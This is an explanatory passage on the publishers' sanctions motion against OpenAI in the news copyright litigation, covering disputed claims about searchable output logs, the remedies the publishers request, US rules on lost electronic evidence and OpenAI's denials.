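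The most disputed allegation is that OpenAI already had tools to search its output logs. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The publishers say a programme called Project Giraffe had already collected and de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023, and had tools to search them for copied text. They also say OpenAI keeps new logs in searchable tables for 30 days, so it could have searched each month's conversations before deleting or compressing them.

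Both sides' statements could be literally true. A company may be able to search 78 million prepared conversations but not tens of billions of compressed ones. OpenAI told the court that it could not search all its outputs for any training data, which is a narrower claim than saying it had no search tool. The publishers call such distinctions semantic games. If their description of the 30-day tables is right, they have a fair point there, because data is much easier to search before compression than after.

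The publishers ask the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, to treat substantial and systematic copying in ChatGPT's answers as established, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay the publishers' costs. They still want to use the sample themselves, but only to show how ChatGPT works. A skewed sample can still prove individual cases, as targeted audits do, so this request is less one-sided than it sounds.

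In the audit procedure for the insurer, a record that the insurer can't produce counts as a failure. American courts are more cautious with lost electronic evidence. Under the federal rules, a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side may order only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The publishers argue that they have shown this intent. They also argue that OpenAI broke court orders, for which separate rules allow strong penalties without a finding of intent.

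OpenAI denies wrongdoing. On the day of the motion, its spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In its formal response in mid-August, OpenAI said it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also described the disputed conduct as routine in hard-fought cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

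The court does not appear to have decided the sanctions motion yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were also waiting for Judge Stein to decide whether he can settle the main copyright questions without a trial.
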